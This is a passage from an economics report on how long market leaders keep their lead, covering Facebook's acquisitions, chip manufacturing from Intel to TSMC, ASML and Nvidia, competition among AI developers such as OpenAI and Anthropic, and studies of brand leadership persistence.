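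A leader can buy challengers more cheaply if it buys them early, but then it has to guess which ones will matter. Zuckerberg's email named Path and Foursquare alongside Instagram. Facebook bought neither, and neither became a serious rival. BuzzFeed News reported in 2019 that Facebook had held talks in 2016 about buying Musical.ly, a video app popular with teenagers. ByteDance bought Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok.

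After that, the most dangerous challenger was TikTok. Its owner, ByteDance, was a large, profitable company with its own plans and did not need Facebook's money. American competition authorities would also have been very unlikely to let Facebook buy TikTok. When Congress ordered ByteDance in 2024 to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, Meta was hardly a possible buyer because it was preparing to stand trial over Instagram. A joint venture whose investors include the software company Oracle took over the American app in January 2026.

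## Scale and learning in chipmaking, from Intel to Nvidia

Intel led the chip industry for about 25 years and then lost its lead in manufacturing, even though scale and experience should protect leaders in chipmaking if they do anywhere. ByteDance could challenge Meta with a good app, but a company that wants to make the most advanced computer chips needs a factory costing $10 billion to $20 billion, according to the policy institute ICLE, and years of practice in running it.

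### What a chipmaker learns by making chips

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a silicon disk called a wafer, and tiny flaws ruin some of them. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90 percent of the copies may be faulty at first, but the failure rate can fall below 10 percent with experience. If a wafer costs $1,000 and holds 200 chips, each working chip costs $50 when 20 work and $5.56 when 180 do.

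Suppose the cost of making a chip falls by 20 percent each time a firm's total past output doubles:

| Chips made so far | Cost of the next chip |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.00 |
| 2 million | $8.00 |
| 4 million | $6.40 |
| 8 million | $5.12 |
| 16 million | $4.10 |

A chipmaker's cost per chip falls by 20 percent each time the total number of chips it has made doubles, so a leader that has made 8 million has about half the cost per chip of a rival that has made 1 million. But each doubling takes more chips than the last, so the rival can catch up if it survives long enough. If the rival's chips cost $10 each at first, then once both firms have made another 8 million, the leader's cost is $4.10 per chip and the rival's is $4.93.

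Irwin and Klenow estimated the learning curve for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, using quarterly prices and the shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share. On average, costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, with estimates of 10 to 27 percent for different generations of chip. The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of other technical progress. When they allowed for a steady trend over time, the average barely changed, but the estimate for one generation dropped from 18 percent to 1 percent.

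They also found that a firm learned about a third as much from a chip its rival made as from one of its own. In the example above, this would cut the cost per chip from $10 to $6.58 for the rival that had made 1 million chips, compared with $5.05 for the leader. Firms learned as much from rivals in other countries as from rivals in their own.

Experience with one generation of memory chips was also little help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial benefit in only two of the seven cases they tested. When the third generation arrived, seven firms entered the market and five left. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, a leader soon had to start learning again almost from scratch. Intel had about 80 percent of the DRAM market in 1974 but only a few percent ten years later, and it stopped making DRAM in 1985.

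Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion about companies that make chips to other firms' designs. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, they use data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a similar learning rate of about 22 percent, but they find that experience with one technology also lowers the cost of others. Their data show only the country where a chip was made, so they have to treat each country as a single firm. The result is still plausible because these manufacturers run several generations of technology side by side. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that learning came from deliberate efforts to reduce faults, and that firms lost some of their knowledge when they moved a new process out of the plant where they had developed it.

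### Why so few manufacturers are left

Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and is out of date after five years, so its owner has to earn back $4 billion a year. If it processes 500,000 wafers a year at full capacity, the building and machines add $8,000 to the cost of each wafer. If it is only half full, they add $16,000. A company therefore needs enough orders to fill a factory before it can afford to build one.

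The number of orders required keeps rising because each generation of factory costs more than the last. ICLE puts the price of the newest lithography machine, which prints the pattern on the wafer, at over $400 million. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over the factories of Intel's rival AMD, stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. According to *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else’s chips*, the number of competitors at the leading edge fell from more than 20 in 2001 to two. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* counts three: Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC.

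### Intel and the phones it missed

After leaving the memory business, Intel concentrated on processors. IBM had chosen an Intel chip for its PC, which gave Intel a huge market. PC sales paid for better factories, which made better processors. Intel was the world's largest chip company by revenue from 1992 until Samsung passed it in 2017, and for much of that time its manufacturing was a year or more ahead of its rivals'.

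Apple offered Intel the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, told The Atlantic in 2013 that he had turned it down because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost. He said the forecast was wrong and sales were 100 times what anyone had expected. On a 20 percent learning curve, making 100 times as many chips cuts the unit cost by 77 percent. Nobody knows whether that curve would have applied to the iPhone chip, but underestimating sales by that much could easily have made a profitable order look unprofitable.

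By 2013 people were buying about three times as many smartphones as PCs. Almost all the phones used processors based on designs from the British company Arm. Intel's mobile division lost more than $7 billion in 2013 and 2014, partly because it paid manufacturers to use its chips, and Intel gave up on phone processors in 2016.

Much of the phone business went to TSMC, giving it the kind of volume that PCs had given Intel. TSMC was founded in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed, so customers could show it their designs without worrying that it would sell a competing product. It made chips for Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Nvidia in the same factories, so when one customer lost sales to another, TSMC often kept the work.

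Intel also made a serious engineering mistake. In its 10-nanometer process, it tried to pack transistors 2.7 times as densely as before without using the newest lithography machines, and too many of the chips were faulty. Intel had planned to introduce the process in about 2016 but did not reach mass production until 2019. TSMC began mass production of its 7-nanometer process in 2018. Process names are brands rather than measurements, and Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, treat the two processes as roughly equal. But TSMC moved on to its next process in 2020, before Intel had recovered.

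TSMC's greater volume helps explain why Intel found it so hard to catch up, but it can't fully explain the delay itself, since Intel still had plenty of money and customers in 2016. AMD, whose chips TSMC now made, went from almost none of the server processor market in 2017 to more than a quarter in 2025. Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its Macs in 2020. These losses left Intel with fewer chips over which to spread the cost of its next factory.

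### Intel's position in 2026

In 2021 Intel decided to win back volume by making chips for other companies. This is difficult because some likely customers compete with Intel in processors, and customers can't simply send Intel the designs they use at TSMC. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that processors from one manufacturer are not direct substitutes for those from another.

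Intel (2026) reported a loss of $18.8 billion for 2024. In August 2025 the United States government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The government paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. It got no board seat, but it did get the right to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. Intel has since sold $23 billion of new shares, which will have reduced the government's percentage unless it bought some of them. The government's original shares were worth about $28.5 billion on October 30, 2026, even after Intel's share price fell 29 percent that day on a weak sales forecast.

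Intel's processor business had been recovering. Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026) reports that its data center sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 78 percent higher than a year earlier. Sales rose because AI systems need ordinary processors as well as specialized ones. The factories' quarterly loss had shrunk from $2.3 billion to $1.9 billion as fewer chips came out faulty. They had revenue of $6.7 billion, but Intel (2026) subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. Most of the factories' work was therefore still for Intel itself, and the outside orders Intel needed had not yet arrived.

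### Why nobody has copied ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers need to print the finest patterns efficiently. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for leading-edge lithography at 10,000, the maximum.

Older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so it can draw much finer lines, but air and glass absorb it. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Two German firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser, and a competitor would need equally good suppliers. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production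 until about 2018. Nikon and Canon, which had once led the lithography market, abandoned EUV during its development.

Much of the knowledge needed to build an EUV machine is in the heads of experienced engineers, so a stolen blueprint would not be enough. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* lists such unwritten know-how among the things a chip industry needs. The market is also small, with ASML selling about 50 EUV machines a year in the mid-2020s. A newcomer that spent $10 billion on development and won a fifth of those sales for ten years would sell 100 machines and have to recover $100 million on each. Its customers would also risk leaving a $20 billion factory idle if the machine didn't work.

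China still has a reason to try to build its own EUV machines, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Goldberg and colleagues found no country apart from the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Progress may therefore be slow, but the export ban has given ASML a challenger that does not need to make a profit.

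Helping to create ASML's monopoly did not guarantee a company success. In 2012 Intel agreed to invest about $4.1 billion in ASML and its research, but TSMC and Samsung used EUV in mass production years before Intel did.

### Nvidia's lead in AI processors

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. It began with graphics processors for video games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use them for other kinds of work. Researchers found that the chips were very good at training AI systems, so sales to gamers had in effect funded the development of Nvidia's next product.

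Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It was $51.2 billion a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia's total revenue is now seven times Intel's.

Analysts in the mid-2020s commonly put Nvidia's share of AI processor sales at 80 to 90 percent, but such figures can leave out chips that companies make for their own use. If Nvidia sold 80 processors, other suppliers sold 10, and Google and Amazon installed 30 of their own, Nvidia would have 89 percent of sales but only 67 percent of the processors.

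Part of Nvidia's advantage is networking. Thousands of processors share the work of training a large AI model, and they constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them idle. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells whole racks of equipment designed to work together. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, also makes it harder to switch to other chips, because programmers have spent years learning it and adapting their code to it. But many of them write AI programs in PyTorch, free software that also runs on other companies' chips. This makes switching easier, though getting the best speed from a different chip still takes a lot of work.

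Nvidia's largest customers have the most to gain from replacing its chips with their own. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, so a processor that sells for $40,000 costs it about $10,000 to produce. If a cloud company could get an equally good chip made for $10,000 by spending $2 billion a year on design and software, and it needed 500,000 processors a year, it would save $13 billion a year after that spending. A company that needed 1,000 would save only $30 million on production, far less than the design and software would cost.

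Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, and the AI developer Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of them. Amazon has a similar chip called Trainium. The giant cloud companies and similar customers still provided 56 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter. Nvidia's sales to them grew 71 percent in a year, compared with 195 percent for its other data center customers. The largest buyers may be shifting some of their work to their own chips, or smaller cloud companies may just be growing faster.

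A rival with a good chip design still needs a manufacturer to produce it. Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, which smaller competitors could not match. While the shortage lasts, this purchase commitment probably protects Nvidia against Google and Amazon better than CUDA does, but new factories will eventually ease the shortage.

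American export controls have shut Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of advanced AI chips there had fallen from 95 percent to zero. In its latest forecast, Nvidia still assumes no revenue from data center processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Huawei and other Chinese designers therefore face little competition from Nvidia in a large market, but their manufacturers struggle to make enough advanced chips because they lack EUV machines.

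Nvidia's lead should be easier to challenge than ASML's or TSMC's, because a competitor can design a chip without building a factory. Scale protected Intel in PC processors, but phones later gave TSMC more volume than PCs had given Intel. Something similar could happen to Nvidia if most AI computing shifts from training models to running them for users. Companies such as Google run the same few models billions of times a day, so they could fill a production line with a cheaper chip designed only for that job.

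## The leading AI developers since 2022

OpenAI took an early lead in AI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It probably still has the most users, but other companies have repeatedly had better models, and Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. Whether a lead in AI lasts therefore depends on whether one measures capability, users or revenue.

### The best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organization Epoch AI, combines a language model's results on many standardized tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven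 weeks. The count runs to early July 2026, when Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

These are changes of model, though, and a developer that beats its own best model keeps the lead. Epoch AI lists the record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead with o3 sixteen days later and then beat o3 with o3-pro, so the leading model changed three times but the leading company only twice. Some of the gaps are also too small to be certain which model was ahead. Gemini scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, with overlapping margins of error. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

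The rankings also leave out models that the public can't use. Epoch AI needs at least four test results to rank a model, and outsiders usually can't test a model its developer hasn't released. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The index would not show a much better model that a developer used only internally.

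Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimates that these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

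These estimates can't include the time a closed model spends in private testing. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, an open-weight developer that matches it in August would be counted as four months behind, though it is seven months behind the company.

### Users and revenue

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in the spring of 2026, most of whom paid nothing, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion*. Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for the company over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

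Both companies often describe their revenue as an annual run rate, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Run rate, early April 2026 | $24 billion | $30 billion |
| Run rate, summer 2026 | over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Actual revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

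OpenAI's first and third run rates come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate*, and the others come from AI Central and Business Today. OpenAI's full-year revenue for 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

All the figures in the table are unaudited. OpenAI is a private company, and the third-quarter revenue figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* came from an unnamed source. The most reliable figures are Anthropic's annual ones, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. Anthropic published them in a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026, and American rules require an auditor to check a company's annual accounts before a listing.

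Run rates are easy to get wrong. In September a source told Reuters that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, but it was about $50 billion. OpenAI had told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 percent, apparently since the start of July. The investors applied that growth to an August figure of $40 billion, which already included some of it.

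The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the full sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 in revenue and the second records $80. This difference probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lead, because it would have to account for $7 billion of the company's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue. Google is missing from the comparison because it earns money from its AI models largely through its other products.

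### How easily customers switch

Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, Anthropic's share of AI spending rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent in March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 46 to 35 percent. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and in a fast-growing market OpenAI's share could fall even if no customers left. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI models like the one in which economists paid people to use Bing.

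For a simple task, a programmer can often switch models by editing a few lines of code. Many products use several models at once. Cursor, a programming tool, combines models from different developers, which is a form of multi-homing.

Switching is harder for a company that has built a complicated product around one model, because its staff have learned where the model fails and how to phrase instructions for it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this kind of lock-in with a theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. Suppose it costs a company $10,000 to adapt a familiar model to a new task and $25,000 to adapt an unfamiliar one. A rival then has to offer more than $15,000 in savings to win the company. If the first developer publishes tools that also work with other models, the cost of adapting the rival's model might fall to $15,000, and savings of just over $5,000 would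 be enough.

In the theory, a developer's best strategy depends on how much customers learn from using its model. If they learn little, the developer shares everything, charges a high price and lets them leave later. If they learn more, it keeps the price high but shares less, which makes it harder for them to leave. If they learn a great deal, it cuts its price at the start so that they build up experience, and earns the money back later. A law that forced the developer to share everything could raise prices, because the developer would no longer expect to keep its customers.

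OpenAI cut some of its prices in 2026, which fits the last of these strategies but could just as well be ordinary competition. Xu and colleagues also assume that the models' basic quality stays fixed, but when a better model appears every few weeks, a customer may have good reason to start learning again.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that leads on tests fade but switching costs last. It points to companies that have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But they may have been spending more on OpenAI's models too. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed from over 140 percent to about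 47 percent, while OpenAI grew by nearly 50 percent with new models and lower prices. Integration may keep customers from leaving Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to have stopped businesses from buying from OpenAI.

### Why rivals catch up, and why there are so few

Competitors can gain knowledge from a leading AI developer in several ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and developers publish many of their methods. A competitor can also ask a rival's model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it helps a follower catch up more than get ahead.

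Grogan (2026) concludes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reasoning in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Nine months earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that the most advanced models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion to train by 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek published its methods, which included using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time. If others can copy such methods, models become a commodity that customers buy mainly on price.

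However, the $6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research or the cost of buying the chips. Customers also have not treated all models as interchangeable. Grogan's paper came out in March 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of that year. In May, The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI together took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. Many businesses were evidently willing to pay for a lead of a few months, or for the service that came with it.

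Epoch AI finds that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics processor are a year or less behind the leading models. It concludes that, to stay ahead, a developer has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue, in Akimitsu's summary, that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent tend to concentrate the market. Like a chip factory, a model costs the same to create however many customers it has, so a developer with fewer customers needs more revenue from each. Economies of scope arise because the same model can serve programmers, lawyers and translators. A company that sells only to lawyers might have to spend almost as much on training for a fraction of the customers.

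The sums involved are already beyond most companies. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its public share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and another $26 billion privately. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has nearly $900 billion in commitments for computing power. Other counts are lower, starting at $518 billion over a decade, partly because some of the agreements are conditional. Because Anthropic has grown, computing costs fell from 201 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026.

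Both arguments can be right because they concern different competitors. Few newcomers can raise this much money, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so capital does little to protect Anthropic from OpenAI. High costs limit the number of leading developers, but copying and competition keep any of them from getting far ahead.

The leading developers have other advantages over newcomers. OpenAI can offer a new product to ChatGPT's users, and Google can put its assistant on Android phones. Usage data may also help developers improve their models, though in web search each extra query helped less as the total grew.

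Anthropic apparently doesn't expect its present lead to be enough. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

### How concentrated the industry is

AI looks like a competitive industry or a highly concentrated one, depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
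|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | about 490 |
| Use through OpenRouter, by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing, by company, 2025 | 1,410 |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups, May 2026 | at least 3,960 |
| Frontier models, by country, 2025 | about 4,040 |
| Fast memory for AI chips, by company, 2025 | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company, 2025 | 8,100 |

Most of these figures come from Akimitsu. The revenue figure is a minimum, based on Anthropic and OpenAI splitting their combined 89 percent share equally (44.5² + 44.5² ≈ 3,960). The country figure is based on Akimitsu's count of 164 frontier models in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. Akimitsu's own country figure for 2026 is 5,539, but it is based on only 23 models.

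The index of 490 appears to count each developer's models regardless of how many people use them. If so, a developer with two obscure models would have twice the weight of a developer whose only model has a hundred million users. Measures based on use or revenue are better for judging who leads the market.

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try different ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) does not use OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited range of customers and models and favors models that are hard to get elsewhere.

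In a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. That share then fell sharply as models from volunteers and Chinese companies became more popular. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers had 15.8 percent, with much of the rest going to individuals and international groups. The leaders in open models have clearly changed, but downloads are a rough measure of use, because a hobbyist and a company with a million customers may each download a model once.

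AI developers compete fiercely over models, which is reassuring for anyone worried that one company will dominate. It is less reassuring about a lead held by one country, because nearly all the important developers are American or Chinese. The developers also depend on the same few suppliers of chip packaging and memory.

### Purchases, licenses and shared investors

Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion on their first day of trading, so a rival could hardly buy the company the way Facebook bought Instagram. Large technology companies have instead absorbed smaller AI developers, often by licensing their technology and hiring their staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million, mostly for a license. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the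 programming start-up Windsurf in 2025.

When a large firm hires most of a start-up's staff instead of buying the company, the start-up survives as a legal entity, so the deal may escape the review that an ordinary purchase would get. It can still have much the same effect on competition as a purchase, because a young AI company's most valuable asset is often its staff. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

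In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run AI models, whoever makes them, so it has good reason to keep that promise. Nvidia could still favor models that run best on its chips.

Chip and cloud companies have also invested in several competing developers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic and later pledged $50 billion to OpenAI, most of it conditional. Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer, bought shares in Anthropic's private sale in November 2026, as did Google, Nvidia and AMD. Grogan criticizes such investments as circular because developers spend much of the money on the investors' own chips and data centers. He thinks this has inflated the developers' valuations.

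The investments also help several developers keep competing. A cloud company would lose bargaining power if one AI developer eliminated the others and became its only large customer, whereas Facebook gained by removing Instagram as a competitor.

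## What the cases have in common, and whether they are typical

The nine cases contain more than nine leads, because IBM led two markets and several firms first had to overtake an earlier leader. The table compares thirteen of these leads:

| Leader | What sustained the lead | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did the firm keep its old market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, American telephones | Patents, then control of the lines | About a century, to 1984 | Antitrust settlement | No |
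| Sony, home video recorders | Early start | Three years, to 1978 | VHS, with longer tapes and more manufacturers | No |
| IBM, mainframes | Customers' own programs | Since the 1950s | Still leads | Yes, but newer computers outgrew it |
| IBM, personal computers | Brand, and the standard it had set | Under ten years | Clones and its own suppliers | No |
| Microsoft, PC operating systems | Programs written for Windows | Since the 1980s | Still leads | Yes, but phones outgrew it |
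| Seagate, desktop disk drives | Ties to desktop computer makers | Most of the 1980s | Conner's smaller drive | Lost the lead for a time, then recovered |
| Nokia, smartphones | Cheap production and wide distribution | Until 2011, four years after the iPhone | Apple's and Google's app stores | No |
| MySpace, social networks | Network effect | A few years, to 2009 | Facebook | No |
| Google, web search | Good results, default contracts and habit | Since the early 2000s | Still leads | Yes |
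| Facebook, social networks | Network effect, purchases and copying | Since 2009 | Still leads, but TikTok competes for users' time | Yes |
| Intel, chips | Sales of PC processors | 25 years, to 2017 | Phones, and a failed manufacturing process | Largely |
| Nvidia, AI processors | Software, networking and reserved factory capacity | Since the 2010s | Still leads | Yes |
| OpenAI, best AI model | Head start | About a year | Rivals with similar methods | No, but it probably still has the most users |

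Five of these leads have not ended, so an average length can't be calculated from the table. Averaging only the finished ones would give too low a figure, because it would leave out IBM's seventy years in mainframes.

### Outgrown or beaten

IBM, Microsoft and Intel kept all or most of their old markets while new markets grew larger. Switching costs held their existing customers but not the people buying a new kind of product. A leader in this position keeps its income for years and can use it to try again in a new market, as Microsoft did in cloud computing.

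Sony, MySpace, IBM's PC division and OpenAI lost their leads to competitors selling much the same product. All four did so within about ten years of the market's beginning, when most eventual customers had not yet chosen a product. Only Bell lost its lead through legal action. Courts have not broken up Microsoft, Google or Meta, though the Google and Meta cases are on appeal.

Nokia either lost its own market or kept it while a new one replaced it, depending on how one defines the market. If the market is smartphones, Apple and the makers of Android phones beat Nokia directly. If phones with large app stores were a new market, Nokia led the old one until hardly anyone wanted its products. Almost any leader keeps its old market if that market is defined narrowly enough. Whether people kept buying the old product is a more informative test, because it distinguishes mainframes, which companies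 still buy, from Symbian phones, which nobody makes now.

### Nineteen leaders out of 25

The marketing professor Peter Golder looked up the market leaders for 100 kinds of product listed in a 1923 book and found that only 23 percent still led in 1997, while 28 percent had failed. Philip Kotler, another marketing professor, wrote in 1997 that 19 of 25 companies that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983. If that were typical, nearly all of the finished leads in the table would be unusually short. But in NYU Stern's *What History Teaches Us about the Endurance of Brands*, Golder traces Kotler's claim to a magazine article that had picked out 25 kinds of product from the same book because they showed lasting leadership.

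Golder's figure is based on two different measures of leadership. The 1923 leaders were the brands that 1,024 college students thought of first, while the 1997 leaders were those with the largest market share. Some brands that seem to have lost the lead may therefore have been famous without ever selling the most. This could explain part of the gap between 23 and 76 percent, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

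Of the brands that ranked first in 1923, 23 percent led their categories in 1997, compared with 11 percent of those that ranked second and 5 percent of those that ranked third. Leaders were more likely to last if their original lead was large. In the 19 well-known categories that one brand had dominated, 42 percent of the leaders kept their place, compared with 15 percent in the 27 categories where no brand had been far ahead. Food and drink had the highest share of leaders that kept their place, at 39 percent, and no clothing brand kept its lead.

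The magazine chose its 25 categories for endurance, while the nine cases are weighted toward trials and collapses, so they could be just as misleading.

### Consumer brands from 1921 to 2010

Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, used a broader sample of 125 consumer product categories. They identified the market leader in 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010, according to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, and compared each date with the next. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* gives the counts behind the percentages:

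| Leader at the next date | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same brand | 330 | 66% |
| A brand that had not led before | 152 | about 30% |
| A former leader that had returned | 18 | 4% |

The 66 percent survival figure is easy to misread because it combines intervals ranging from 5 to 41 years. At that rate, half the leaders would be gone after about 8 years if the interval were 5 years, but after about 68 years if it were 41. The figure would also have been different if the researchers had chosen other dates from the same history.

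Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that it took 12 to 52 years for half of market leaders to lose their place, depending on the era and the type of product. Leaders in food and household supplies lasted longer than those in clothing and durable goods. Leaders also lasted longer during economic slowdowns, and longer in earlier eras than in recent ones.

Over short periods, the leaders in these same markets rarely change. More than 95 percent of leading brands keep their lead from one year to the next, according to Tuck School of Business' *Don't Cry for Coca-Cola*, which describes an earlier version of the study. But if 97 percent keep it each year, half have lost it after 23 years. *Empirical Generalizations About Market Evolution and Stationarity* (Dekimpe and Hanssens, 1995) reviewed over 400 earlier analyses and found that market shares were mostly stable. The difference in time span helps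 reconcile this finding with Golder's results, because a brand that holds steady in five years of data can still lose its lead in the next twenty.

Golder, Irwin and Mitra conclude that a brand that loses the lead almost never regains it. The 4 percent figure makes this look more certain than it is, because it includes the 330 of 500 intervals in which the lead did not change. Former leaders regained the lead in 18 of the other 170, or about 11 percent. A return could not appear in a category's first interval, because the data contained no earlier leader.

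The researchers also had quarterly data on 883 categories from 2003 to 2008, in which returns were common. Within three quarters of losing the lead, 1,004 brands regained it. Another 219 did so over the following 13 quarters, and only four in the two quarters after that. The data can miss later returns because they cover only 23 quarters, so a brand that lost its lead in the tenth quarter can be followed for just 13 more. The quickest returns probably also include many close contests in which a discount or a seasonal promotion briefly changed the order. The counts therefore don't show that a fallen leader has only nine months to recover.

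The researchers dropped categories whose sales had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens, and this omission matters more for technology. Underwood, the leading typewriter brand in 1923, had about as much revenue as IBM in 1937. By 1957 IBM had moved into electric typewriters and computers, and its revenue was about 15 times Underwood's. Because the sample excludes leaders whose markets disappeared, it misses much of the pattern that IBM, Microsoft and Intel illustrate.

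### How long chance alone keeps a leader in front

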